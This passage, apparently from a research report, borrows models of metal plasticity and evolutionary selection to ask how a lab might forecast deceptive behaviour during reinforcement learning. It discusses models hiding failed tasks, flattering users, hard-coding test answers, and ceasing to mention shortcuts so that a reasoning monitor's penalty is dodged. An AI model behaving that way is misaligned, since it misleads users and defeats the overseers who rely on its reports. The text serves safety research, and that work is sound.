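The first term is storage. A moving dislocation travels some distance before an obstacle stops it, and then stays in the crystal. If the obstacles are other dislocations, this distance is proportional to the gap between them, so the storage rate is proportional to √ρ. The second term is dynamic recovery. Two dislocations of opposite sign that pass close enough cancel out and leave a perfect lattice. A moving dislocation meets more dislocations of opposite sign when the density is higher, so this loss is proportional to ρ. Both constants have a physical meaning. In the version that Wu and Zaiser (2021) analyse in *Thermodynamic considerations on a class of dislocation-based constitutive models*, k₁ depends on how many gaps a dislocation crosses before it stops, and k₂ on how close two dislocations must come to cancel.

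For illustration, let k₁ be 2 × 10⁸ per metre and k₂ be 10. At a density of 10¹⁴, storage then adds 2 × 10¹⁵ per unit of strain and recovery removes 10¹⁵, so shearing the copper by 0.01 raises the density by about a tenth. The strength rises from 37 MPa to 51 MPa at a strain of 0.1 and 60 MPa at 0.2, then levels off near 74 MPa, where storage and recovery balance. Nobody has to measure the density again, because the right-hand side contains only ρ and two constants.

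A single density is sometimes too coarse. Copper's layers can slide in 12 combinations of plane and direction, called slip systems. *Dislocation Density-Based Plasticity Model from Massive Discrete Dislocation Dynamics Database* (2020) compared the equation with a large set of simulations that follow individual dislocations, and extended it to give each slip system its own density. For a given direction of loading, the extended equation needed only a few fitted coefficients to follow all 12 densities over the whole range of strain. It still has far fewer variables than a model that tracks every dislocation, although some of its terms describe the simulation results without explaining them.

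### Equal densities, different behaviour

Suppose we stretch one piece of copper and compress another until both have a dislocation density of 10¹⁴ per square metre. The Taylor relation predicts the same strength for both. But if we then pull on them, the stretched piece yields at about the stress it carried before, while the compressed piece yields at a lower stress. This is the Bauschinger effect, and it means that dislocation density alone is not a sufficient state variable once the load can change direction.

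The Kocks–Mecking equation can't fix this, because it gives the same dislocation density whichever way the metal deforms. Wu and Zaiser note that the original papers considered only steady pulling, and that modelling a reversed load requires an extra term for its direction. *Thermodynamic theory of dislocation-mediated plasticity* (2009) criticises such terms because they introduce an abrupt mathematical switch that a sound physical equation could not contain. Its theory adds a different variable, an "effective temperature" that describes how disordered the dislocations are.

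Le and Tran (2018), in *Thermodynamic dislocation theory*, used a version of that theory to simulate a reversal in a copper crystal 5.1 micrometres thick. They sheared it to a strain of 0.08, then reversed the load. While the load was coming off, the number of dislocations stayed constant. Even so, permanent deformation in the reverse direction began at a much lower stress than the crystal had just been carrying. The explanation lies in where the dislocations were. Dislocations of opposite signs had piled up against the crystal's two edges, and the pile-ups opposed further deformation in the same direction. This opposing stress is the *back stress*, τ_B. A forward load has to overcome it as well as the ordinary resistance τ_Y, while a reversed load acts in the same direction as the back stress:

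forward: τ = τ_Y + τ_B

reverse: τ = τ_Y − τ_B

If the ordinary resistance is 37 MPa and the back stress is 10 MPa, the crystal yields at 47 MPa in the forward direction and 27 MPa in reverse. In Le and Tran's crystal, the back stress was so large that reverse deformation began before the forward load had been fully removed.

Modellers therefore gave the back stress its own equation, in which it typically grows with permanent strain and decays in proportion to its own size. Others returned to modelling the dislocations. Bammann's model, as Horstemeyer and Bammann describe it, uses two dislocation densities. The first counts dislocations that accumulate by chance and strengthen the metal equally in both directions. The second counts those that must be present wherever the lattice curves, and it accounts for the directional part of the strengthening. Microscopists can estimate this second density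 from the curvature, which makes it an attractive variable. In simulations for *A GND-based back stress model for reverse loading in metal sheets* (2025), it rose during forward shear, fell after the reversal and then rose again. These changes reproduced the early yielding and a later pause in hardening without extra fitted terms.

Networks can fail in the same way, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* with only two weights. Their smallest network has weights a and w, and its output is u = aw. The target output is 2. One copy starts with a = 1 and w = 1, and another with a = 2 and w = ½, so both start with an output of 1. Under an idealised, continuous form of training,

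du/dt = −K(u − 2), where K = a² + w²

K is 2 in the first copy and 4.25 in the second, so the second copy's output starts to move toward the target more than twice as fast. The output's current value is therefore not enough to predict its next one. Tracking K as well solves this problem, because K's rate of change, −4u(u − 2), depends only on the output u. But u and K are two variables, no fewer than the two weights they replace.

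The reduction can be much greater in a larger network. Wang and colleagues trained one with 720 weights on three examples and found 15 averages that predicted its outputs on those examples to about 13 decimal places. When they instead held the counterpart of K at its starting value, the errors grew during training. The 15 averages are enough only while no neuron switches on or off for any of the three inputs, and they don't determine what the network does with other inputs. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for a subset of these networks, predicting the output exactly for every possible input requires at least two-thirds as many variables as weights. A laboratory that wants to forecast one behaviour on a fixed set of prompts may therefore need far fewer variables than one that wants to forecast everything its model might do.

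### How large a sample has to be

Dislocation density is an average, useful only over a volume that contains many dislocations. At 10¹⁴ per square metre, about 100 lines cross a cube one micrometre wide. If the lines were scattered at random, their number would vary by about 10% from cube to cube and the Taylor strength by about 5%. A cube ten micrometres wide contains about 10,000 lines, and its strength would vary by only 0.5%. Engineers call the smallest sample whose average can stand for the whole material a *representative volume element*.

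The sample also has to be small compared with the part and with the distance over which the load changes. *Anisotropic dual-continuum representations for multiscale poroelastic materials* (2020) writes the two conditions together as

s ≪ S ≪ L

where s is the size of the details, S the size of the sample and L the size of the whole body. This is scale separation in its spatial form. A bracket several centimetres wide easily satisfies it. Le and Tran's crystal does not, since its pile-ups take up a sizeable part of its thickness, and when they made the crystal ten times thicker its hardening curve changed substantially. Wu and Zaiser add that the sample must be larger than the distances dislocations usually travel. Otherwise the equation also has to account for lines that enter and leave.

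Researchers have practical ways to find how large a sample must be. One, which *Representative Volume Element* (2025) attributes to Rodney Hill, is to load a sample once with uniform forces on its surface and once with uniform displacements. If both give nearly the same stiffness, the sample is large enough. Another, which *Simulation-Free Determination of Microstructure Representative Volume Element Size via Fisher Scores* (2024) credits to Kanit and colleagues, is to simulate larger and larger samples until the results stabilize. Averaging over many small samples reduces random scatter but, according to *Additive general integral equations in thermoelastic micromechanics of composites* (2026), leaves the errors caused by the samples' edges. Similarly, a laboratory that runs hundreds of experiments on a tiny neural network could get very precise results that are wrong for a large one.

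For prevalence, the sample is a set of answers, and ordinary statistics gives the number needed. A representative piece of the network itself is much harder to define. Atoms mostly interact with their neighbours, so averaging over a region makes sense, but a neuron may take input from every neuron in the layer below. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), which applies coarse-graining methods from physics to networks, acknowledges that locality has a different meaning in networks.

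A theory of neural network training might rely on separation in time instead of separation in space. In the simplified network of *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026), one quantity changes quickly at first while another hardly moves, and then both drift slowly together. If the slow quantity determined the fast one, the fast one would not need its own equation. But the paper assumes this separation based on numerical runs and proves only part of it. Simon and colleagues describe a broader hope, the Discretization Hypothesis, that real networks roughly approximate infinitely large ones, whose behaviour is simpler. They say that nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it. Averages may still work well in large networks, but for now each average needs its own experimental support.

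### Five tests for a candidate variable

The history of these metal models suggests five tests, which can be applied to density and back stress before any network measure.

| Test | Dislocation density | Back stress |
|---|---|---|
| Can people measure it? | Yes, with an electron microscope | Indirectly, by reversing the load |
| Do it and the other variables predict its next value? | Yes, under steady loading | Yes, if the direction of loading is known |
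| Does it fix the property of interest? | Strength in one direction | The difference between directions |
| Does it carry over to new conditions? | Partly, since the constants change with temperature | Partly, since it depends on the size of the crystal |
| Can people change it? | Yes, by annealing or further deformation | Yes, by annealing or reversing the load |

A network's weights and internal activity are easy to record, but nobody has a definition of an internal sign of deception comparable to microscopists' agreed definition of a dislocation. Simon and colleagues also caution that most large-scale statistics of networks don't seem to follow any simple law, so an easily recorded number may not be useful in an equation.

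A variable can also be measurable but fail to predict its own next value, as the output of the two-weight network does. Adding variables doesn't always solve this problem. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) studies a simplified version of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates different parts of a text. The simplified model's averages evolve through an infinite series of equations, so a forecaster would have to cut the series off and accept the error. A laboratory can test its list of variables in much the same way as with the two pieces of copper. It can find two checkpoints with the same values but different histories, give both the same further training, and see whether they diverge. If they do, the list is incomplete.

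Predicting the variables is useful only if they determine the property that the laboratory cares about. Suppose the laboratory can perfectly forecast how strongly some internal feature responds to mentions of a grader. It would still have to show that models with the same value hide failures equally often, on unfamiliar tasks as well as on those it used to find the feature. The Taylor relation links dislocation density to a metal's strength, but establishing a similar relation for deception would require separate experiments.

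Even a good relation may stop holding when conditions change. *Dislocation evolution during plastic deformation* reports that α falls as temperature rises and when dislocations form cells. In its simulations, the Taylor relation fitted well only up to a strain of 0.7%. Engineers can remeasure the constants for each alloy and temperature, and an AI laboratory may have to do the same for each model and training method, perhaps even during a run. Soubki and colleagues note that the pattern of activity that represents a trait may shift during training, so a measure may need refitting at later checkpoints. They avoided this in their own experiment by training only the layers above the one they measured, but they doubt that this would be practical in a real run.

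Some evidence is encouraging for the laboratory's case. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) examined the internal geometry associated with sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Under training from rewards alone, the geometry's overlap with its original form stayed around 0.94 to 0.95, while runs that included SFT changed it more. A measure fitted at the SFT checkpoint might therefore stay valid through the RL run, although a stable geometry doesn't prove that the measure's relation to behaviour is stable. Simon and colleagues compare training that barely alters a network's internal representations to elastic deformation, and training that reorganises them to plastic deformation. They cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is close to elastic. If RL on mathematics and programming is too, the laboratory may need fewer variables, but a long run could push the network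 out of that range, as a large load does to copper.

Finally, a variable that nobody can change can still help the laboratory decide whether to start a run, but not how to improve it. Soubki and colleagues suggest one way to act on an unwanted trait, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ × trait score

They have not tested this penalty, and it carries a risk that annealing does not. Heat removes dislocations without affecting the microscope used to count them, but training against a score can change how well the score measures the trait. If the score detects 80 of every 100 hidden failures, the penalty makes those 80 less rewarding and leaves the other 20 as rewarding as before. The score could then fall mainly because the remaining failures are the kind it misses. To find out whether the model has become more honest, a laboratory using such a penalty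 would need a second measure of hidden failures that plays no part in the reward.

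## Which internal measurements of a network could serve as state variables

The laboratory needs a few numbers from its SFT checkpoint that pass the five tests dislocation density had to pass: people can measure them, people can predict their next values from their current ones, they bear on behaviour, they carry over to new conditions, and people can act on them. No candidate so far passes all five. Some have good equations for how they change but no known connection to honesty, while others concern honesty directly but change in ways nobody can yet calculate.

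### Overlaps with a teacher

The best equations come from teacher–student models, in which one network, the teacher, defines the right answers and another, the student, learns to reproduce them. Researchers choose the teacher, so they know exactly what the student has to learn. *RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. The student has D weights, w, and the teacher has D fixed weights, w*. In each episode the student makes T yes-or-no decisions, each about a new list of D random numbers. It multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is positive. The teacher does the same with its own weights. In the simplest version, the student earns a reward only if all T decisions match the teacher's, and it is never told which ones were wrong.

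Two numbers are enough to describe the student:

Q = w·w / D

R = w·w* / D

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Q measures the size of the student's weights, and R measures how well they line up with the teacher's, whose own size is 1. The ratio ρ = R/√Q is 0 when the two lists are unrelated and 1 when they point the same way. It fixes the probability that a single decision is right:

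P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

This is one half for an untrained student. If failure carries no penalty, the overlaps change according to

dR/dt = (η/√(2π)) (1 + ρ) P^(T−1)

dQ/dt = η √(2Q/π) (1 + ρ) P^(T−1) + (η²/T) P^T

where t is the number of episodes divided by D, and η is the learning rate multiplied by the size of the reward. The right-hand sides contain only Q, R and settings that the researchers chose, so the equations are closed.

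For episodes of 12 decisions, an untrained student has one chance in 2,048 of getting the other 11 right, so R hardly changes. Once ρ reaches 0.9, R grows about 700 times as fast. The equations therefore predict a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement. In simulations with 900 weights and 12 decisions, the reward, R and Q all closely followed the calculated curves.

The closure is exact only under strong assumptions. The inputs must be Gaussian (drawn from a bell curve), so that Q and R determine every average in the update. The number of weights must be infinite, so that chance differences between runs disappear. *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019), which treats two-layer students and teachers, also assumes that training uses each example only once. Otherwise the weights become tied to particular examples in ways the overlaps don't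 capture. Patel and colleagues add the condition that the student's decisions must not affect what it sees next. A language model violates this condition when it generates text, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next.

A general way to find a closed set is to start with the statistic people care about and work out which others they need to predict it. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (2022) does this for stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm. K entered the description of the two-weight network in the same way. The paper acknowledges that the choice is more open-ended when the problem has less structure, and a chat model certainly has less.

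Recent models are closer to how laboratories train networks. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) puts a student through SFT and then RL. It separates the inputs into signal and noise parts, and tracks the student's size and its overlap with the teacher in each. The equations for these quantities now close only approximately. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) trains a student on one teacher and then another, and tracks its overlap with both. A similar model could use one teacher for correct code and another for honest reports, with equations for how far training on the first moves the student away from the second.

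Researchers can also use these models to decide what to look for in larger systems. In one version of their model, Patel and colleagues reward the student for getting at least n of 13 decisions right. A lower n speeds up learning at first but leaves the student less accurate in the end, because the lenient rule also rewards some wrong decisions. They found a similar trade-off when they trained agents on variants of the video games Bossfight and Pong. They also found that a large enough penalty for failure creates a second stable state with poor accuracy, where most students end up. Learning slows as the penalty approaches that threshold.

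But the researchers can measure R only because they know w*. Nobody knows the weights of a perfectly honest coding assistant, and a laboratory that did could use them directly instead of training the model. The equations also describe how fast the student comes to resemble its teacher, whatever the teacher is like. If we replace the teacher's weights with their negatives, the new teacher gives the opposite answer to every question and the student learns those answers instead, but the equations stay exactly the same.

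### Learning mechanics and its critics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues cited five lines of work as evidence that a theory of deep learning is emerging. One studies solvable models and another studies idealised networks of infinite size. The other three look for simple laws in experimental data, rules about training settings such as the learning rate, and regularities that appear in very different networks.

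The clearest success is the scaling law. Within a family of models, the final loss follows a power law, falling as compute, data or network size increases. If doubling the compute cuts the loss by 5%, doubling it again cuts the loss by about another 5%. No theory can reliably calculate the exponent in advance, but once researchers have measured it, they can extrapolate to runs they have not yet done. Engineers can also tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one, provided they scale the network's other settings correctly. Both methods make predictions before an expensive run, and the laboratory wants to be able to do the same for deception.

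Some quantities settle at predictable values during training. The *sharpness* of the loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. If training has overshot a minimum by a distance x along a direction of curvature h, one step with learning rate η changes that distance to

x → (1 − ηh) x

When the curvature h is larger than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01 the limit is 200, and at a curvature of 210 each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −1.1. In experiments that compute each update from the whole dataset, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there, and training does not fail. Theorists can explain fairly well why the sharpness stops climbing, but not why it climbs. RL on a language model uses small random batches and more elaborate update rules, for which the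 theory is less complete.

Simon and colleagues also answer sceptics who point out that able people have tried for decades. They reply that modern networks have only recently provided so much to measure and explain, and that other sciences took decades too. This is a reason to keep trying, but it isn't evidence of success. Their answer to critics who consider language models too complicated is stronger. Theories of small pieces of the problem, such as the rule for carrying over learning rates, are already useful without a theory of the whole. They also doubt that AI will solve the problem alone before people do, and argue that human overseers will need a theory they can read.

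For safety, the most serious objection is that these statistics don't capture what the data mean. A rule for setting the learning rate works about as well on honest text as dishonest text, just as the student's equations hold for either teacher. Simon and colleagues partly concede this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of features and circuits to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and they accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

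The objection does not rule out every such theory, though. Some of the infinite-size theories depend on the data, because the network's weights grow along the directions that matter for the task. A fact about meaning can also enter an equation as a number once someone has decided what to count. In the arithmetic experiment of Soubki and colleagues, the important fact about the data was how often the suggestion was right. A theory of learning could use that number, but people who know what deception looks like would first have to choose it as a variable, because the theory would not have identified it as something to measure.

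### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory offers a different kind of measurement. In its formula for the odds of a simple solution over a complex one, λ stood for complexity. This λ is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), and it has an exact definition. Take weights at the bottom of a dip in the loss and ask what volume of nearby weights has a loss within ε of the minimum. For small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

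volume ∝ ε^λ

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. If the loss is a² + b², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just a², the region is a strip whose width shrinks as √ε, so λ is ½. Dividing ε by 100 makes the disc's area 100 times smaller but the strip's only 10 times smaller. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that its weights have more room to vary while the loss stays low.

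Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead start at the checkpoint and take a random walk through nearby weights, with a pull toward low loss and another back toward the start. They then calculate

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

where nβ sets the strength of the pull toward low loss.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to RL by replacing the loss with *regret*, the difference between the best possible average reward and the reward the agent earns. They prove that an idealised Bayesian learner makes the same trade between performance and simplicity, provided that no course of events earns more than the best policy, a condition that deterministic environments meet. The theory predicts that such a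 learner will begin with simple policies that have high regret and move in jumps to complex ones with low regret.

They tested this with a simulated mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and could be anywhere in the others. They estimated the coefficient in 25 runs in which the cheese was deliberately placed in the corner in 40% of episodes and sometimes landed there by chance in the rest.

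| Stage of training | What the mouse does | Average LLC | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Second | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Third | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each jump the regret fell sharply and the coefficient rose sharply. Elliott and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similar rises in small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) and in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. An agent whose training stopped at the second stage would have the same flaw as the one that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

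In these runs, the coefficient rose while the regret was falling, so it recorded the change rather than warning of it. The theory does include a forecast, because by the odds formula an ideal learner should switch solutions when n/log n, with n now counting episodes, reaches the rise in λ divided by the fall in regret. But this requires the complexity and regret of the next solution, which nobody can measure at a checkpoint that hasn't reached it. An earlier run could supply them, but the staff would then already have seen when the change came. Nobody knows how closely ordinary training follows the ideal learner's schedule, either.

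When Elliott and colleagues did calculate the timing of a jump, they didn't use the coefficient at all. For the move from the first stage to the second, they fitted

updates needed ≈ −180 + 688s + 15.1h

where s is the share of episodes with the cheese placed at random, and h is roughly how many moves ahead the reward makes the mouse look. With s at 0.6 and h at 50, this gives about 990 updates. The worst error was 9.1%, an impressive fit from two settings that the researchers knew before training began. It is still a fit to runs they had already seen, and it applies to one small grid.

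One observation suggests that the coefficient might give a warning elsewhere. Late in the third stage it drifted downward although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so it responds to something that a behavioural test misses. Researchers could test this by estimating the coefficient at closely spaced checkpoints, both in runs that are about to jump and in runs that are not.

The amount of computation would be a problem. Each estimate used five walks of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 grid layouts at every step, or 144 million layouts in total. Badly chosen settings also make the result unusable. The walk can reach better weights, which in effect trains the agent, or it can drift to a policy no better than any other. If it stays too close to the start, noise obscures the signal.

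Researchers would learn little about a network's motives from its coefficient, even if they could estimate it reliably and with little compute. A mouse that always went to the bottom-right corner would presumably have about the same coefficient as one that always went to the top-left. Researchers can learn more by estimating separate coefficients for parts of a network, and they have already used this method to find attention heads taking on different roles in a transformer. They have also begun to use related measurements to choose changes to the training data, and Elliott and colleagues suggest doing this for reinforcement learning.

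### Updates that lie along one direction

A much cheaper candidate is the change in the weights itself. Language models store most of their weights in matrices, rectangular tables that turn one list of signals into another. Subtract a matrix before RL from the same matrix afterwards, and call the difference ΔW. Any such difference is a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern in the input, v, and adds one pattern to the output, u. The pieces come in order of size, σ, from largest to smallest. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, describing the first piece takes 8,193 numbers, while the whole matrix takes almost 17 million.

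Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the first piece of each matrix's update and scaled it up to the size of the whole update. The resulting models retained, on average, 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. On one geometry problem, a model with the reduced update gave the same conversational opening and correct answer as the fully trained model. The result did not hold for SFT, where the update was 10 to 100 times larger and performance depended on many more pieces.

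During RL, the main direction also changes roughly linearly with the model's accuracy, with an average R² of 0.914, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A direction has thousands of coordinates and a run has far fewer checkpoints, so a good fit is easier to get than it sounds. Extrapolation is a better test. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, with three RL methods. They used checkpoints from the first part of a run to project the main direction forward, then scored the resulting model on six reasoning benchmarks.

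| RL method | Score after 40% of training | Extrapolated from there | Score after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

The extrapolation gained nearly all of the remaining improvement for DAPO, about two-thirds for GRPO and just under half for RLOO. It gained only a third when applied to the first 10% of a GRPO run. Cai and colleagues accurately report that the results at 40% retain more than 96% of the final performance, or close to it, but the model already had 88% of its final GRPO score before any extrapolation.

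The method also uses the fully trained model's accuracy, which a laboratory wouldn't have when making a real forecast. Cai and colleagues relate the direction to *relative accuracy*, which they define as a fraction of that final accuracy, and extrapolate to a value of 1. The laboratory would have to guess the final accuracy or estimate it from a scaling law.

The main results cover only reasoning benchmarks, which cannot detect the behaviour the laboratory worries about. A model that fails a coding task gets no marks whether it admits the failure or hides it, so the share of hidden failures could double without changing the score. The small pieces that Cai and colleagues discarded might therefore matter for honesty even if they make no difference to accuracy.

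A laboratory could easily check this by giving the extrapolated model and the fully trained one the same 10,000 impossible tasks and comparing how often each hides its failure. If the rates agree, the laboratory could build the extrapolated model after 40% of a run and test it for deception. This would forecast deception without requiring an equation for it. The laboratory would still have to complete the first 40% of the run, because the direction doesn't exist until RL has begun.

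### Concept directions and their drift

Of all the candidates, learned features and concept directions have the most direct connection to behaviour. To find a direction for hidden failures, the staff could collect some answers in which the SFT checkpoint hides a failed task and others in which it admits one. They would record the model's internal activity during each answer and subtract the averages:

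d = (average activity when hiding) − (average activity when admitting)

The score of a new answer is how far the model's activity on that answer lies along d. A score like this takes little compute, and researchers can test whether d affects the model's behavior by adding it to the model's activity and checking whether the model hides more failures.

The method assumes that the concept corresponds to a single direction. Simon and colleagues say this assumption needs a firmer mathematical basis, and they list the formal definition of a feature among the field's open problems. There is some evidence that different networks learn similar internal representations, more so as they become larger and more capable. This would help a direction found in one model carry over to the next. But how similar the representations appear depends heavily on the similarity measure researchers choose.

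A concept direction can rotate during a long RL run, which makes it harder to use as a state variable. Sycophancy's internal geometry kept an overlap of about 0.95 with its original form under training from rewards alone. If we read that number as the cosine of an angle, the direction rotated by about 18 degrees, and the old direction now has a component of 0.31 at right angles to the new one. Through that component, a large change in an unrelated concept could alter the score. Refitting the direction regularly solves this, but each refit needs new labelled answers, and the forecaster has to predict how the direction moves as well as how strongly the model uses it.

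The second problem can occur even if the direction does not rotate. Suppose most of the hidden failures at the SFT checkpoint are honest mistakes, in which the model wrongly believes that its program works. The direction then mainly tracks this confusion. RL makes the model better at noticing errors, so the score falls. If the reward also favours confident reports, the model may start to hide failures it has noticed, which the direction was never fitted to detect. The staff would see the score fall while the behaviour became more common. To catch this, they would need to check the score against fresh examples during the run, including examples of deliberate concealment.

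There is no rule yet for predicting how such a score will change over thousands of RL updates. The direction may be the right thing to measure at the start of a run, but by itself it gives only the score's current value.

### When training acts on the measurement

Drift is worse when the training itself rewards a better reading. Suppose the staff monitor the model's written reasoning for shortcuts, such as hard-coding the answers a test expects, and during RL they subtract reward whenever the reasoning mentions one. What the monitor counts is a product:

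rate of discussed shortcuts = (rate of shortcuts) × (chance that the model mentions one)

If the model takes a shortcut in 10% of tasks and mentions nine out of ten shortcuts, the monitor finds them in 9% of tasks. After the penalty, it might find them in only 3%. The model could cause this drop by taking a third as many shortcuts, or by taking just as many and mentioning only three in ten. Both changes reduce the penalty equally, but in the second case unmentioned shortcuts rise from 1% of tasks to 7%.

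Written reasoning is easier to alter than internal activity, but the same thing could happen to a concept direction if its score were part of the reward. Selecting models by score has a milder version of this effect. If a laboratory trains 20 models and releases the one with the lowest deception score, it favours honest models, but also models whose deception the score underestimates. Staff can still use a score to decide whether to start a run or change its data, but they need to check the result with a separate measure that played no part in that decision.

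### Comparing the candidates

A decision made before RL begins can't use the main update direction, which is not yet available, or the teacher's weights, which are unknown. That leaves the concept direction as the only candidate in the table with a direct link to deception, and a forecaster would have to supply the missing rule for how the behaviour spreads. Once RL starts, the update direction becomes the most promising addition because it takes little compute to calculate and is at least partly predictable.

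| Candidate | Can people measure it? | Can they predict its next value? | Does it bear on deception? | Does it carry over? | Can people act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a teacher | Only if they know the teacher's weights | Yes, in solvable models | Only if the teacher defines honesty | Some broad patterns do | Yes, through the reward |
| Sharpness | Yes | Partly, since it settles near 2/η | No known link | Across many networks, for whole-dataset updates | Yes, through the learning rate |
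| Local learning coefficient | Yes, at high cost | Not yet | Only through complexity | Similar rises in several small systems | Possibly, through the training data |
| Main update direction | Yes, once RL has begun | Partly, from early checkpoints | Untested | Across several models and RL methods, but not to SFT | Yes, by scaling the update |
| Concept direction | Yes, with labelled answers | Not yet | Yes, until its meaning drifts | Often needs refitting | Yes, but training on it can spoil it |

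## Predicting how behaviours spread during reinforcement learning

Suppose the laboratory can reliably detect hidden failures and finds that its SFT checkpoint hides 0.2% of its failures. It still needs a rule for predicting the figure at the end of the RL run from this starting figure. Several research groups have borrowed one from evolutionary biology, where researchers have long had to predict how common a trait will become. In their version, the population is all the answers a model might give, and each update makes some answers more probable and others less.

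### The Price equation

Each answer has a trait score s, which is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The average of s over the model's answers, T, is the behaviour's prevalence. An update multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor ω. For example, an answer whose probability rises from 0.010 to 0.013 has an ω of 1.3. The probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average of ω must be 1.

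Let Δs be any change that the update makes to an answer's own score. The change in the average is then

ΔT = E[ω(s + Δs)] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

where E is an average over the model's answers before the update. The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s]. It is positive when the answers that gain probability tend to be the ones with the trait. Soubki and colleagues derived this formula for language models and found that it was the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency.

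Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user. An update multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor ω, which is 1.3 for flattering answers and 0.925 for all others. The average of ω is 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.925 = 1, so the probabilities still sum to 1. Let s be 1 for flattering answers and 0 for all others. The average of ωs is 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26, so the covariance of ω and s is 0.26 − 0.2 = 0.06, and the share of flattering answers rises by that amount, from 20% to 26%.

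The covariance is the *selection* term. The other term, *transmission*, is zero for any behaviour that people can identify from the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint produced it. Transmission matters for measurements taken inside the network. If the update also lowered each answer's internal flattery score by 0.05, the average internal score would rise by only 0.01, even though flattery itself rose by 0.06.

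The reward acts only through ω, so a behaviour can spread without anyone rewarding it, as long as it tends to occur in answers that gain probability for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*. They compare it to a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, in which Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness and within a few generations also got floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

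### Three experiments with the equation

Soubki and colleagues began with a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

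They then measured sycophancy on the arithmetic questions with suggested answers, giving the model each of 512 test questions with two different wrong suggestions. If a model answers B 70% of the time when the suggestion is B, and 5% of the time when it is C, the suggestion is responsible for 65 percentage points. For each update they sampled 2,048 answers, calculated each one's probability before and after the update, and used the ratio as ω. Averaged over three runs, the sum of the estimated changes over 100 updates came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

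Sycophancy stayed near zero when the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time. With four options, such suggestions are no better than random guesses, so there was no reason for training to make answers that followed them more likely.

The last experiment tracked features inside a model of about two billion weights while it trained on school mathematics problems. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features, provided 32,768 candidates. The researchers followed 15 of them: five whose activity correlated most positively with reward before training, five whose activity correlated most negatively, and five with almost no correlation. Over 20 updates, the estimated changes had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones and a slope of 1.02, where a perfect match would give 1 for both. Features that began with a positive correlation generally became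 more active, and those that began with a negative correlation generally became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, but the model kept getting better at mathematics after that.

These close matches are weaker evidence than they look. The Price equation is true by algebra for any update, so the experiments mainly show that a few thousand sampled answers are enough to estimate its terms. The experiments also used ω, which nobody can calculate until the update has happened. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the equation an "accounting mechanism" and saying that forecasting a run would need a closure for how the model and its traits change. The initial correlations are more relevant to forecasting because they were available before training. They gave the general direction of change, but couldn't be used to predict its size or that it would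 stop so early.

### Reflection's forecasting equation

A closure has to replace ω with something people can measure in advance. The AI company Reflection used one while training Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion weights, and describes it in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Let p be the fraction of answers that show a behaviour, and let g be the behaviour's *selective advantage*. This is how much more reward answers with the behaviour earn on average than answers without it, divided by the standard deviation of rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt. For example, if hidden failures earn 0.1 more than the alternatives, and the standard deviation within a group is typically 0.5, then g is 0.2. GRPO scores answers relative to their group, so the scores average zero. Answers with the behaviour therefore score g(1 − p) on average, and other answers score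 −gp.

Reflection assumes that each batch of training changes a behaviour's log-weight, the logarithm of its unnormalised probability, in proportion to its share of the answers times its average score. For the behaviour this gives κη × p × g(1 − p), where κη is a learning constant that depends on the training recipe. For the other answers it gives κη × (1 − p) × (−gp), the same amount with the opposite sign. Subtracting one from the other gives the rate of change of the log-odds, L = log(p/(1 − p)):

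dL/dt = 2κη g p(1 − p)

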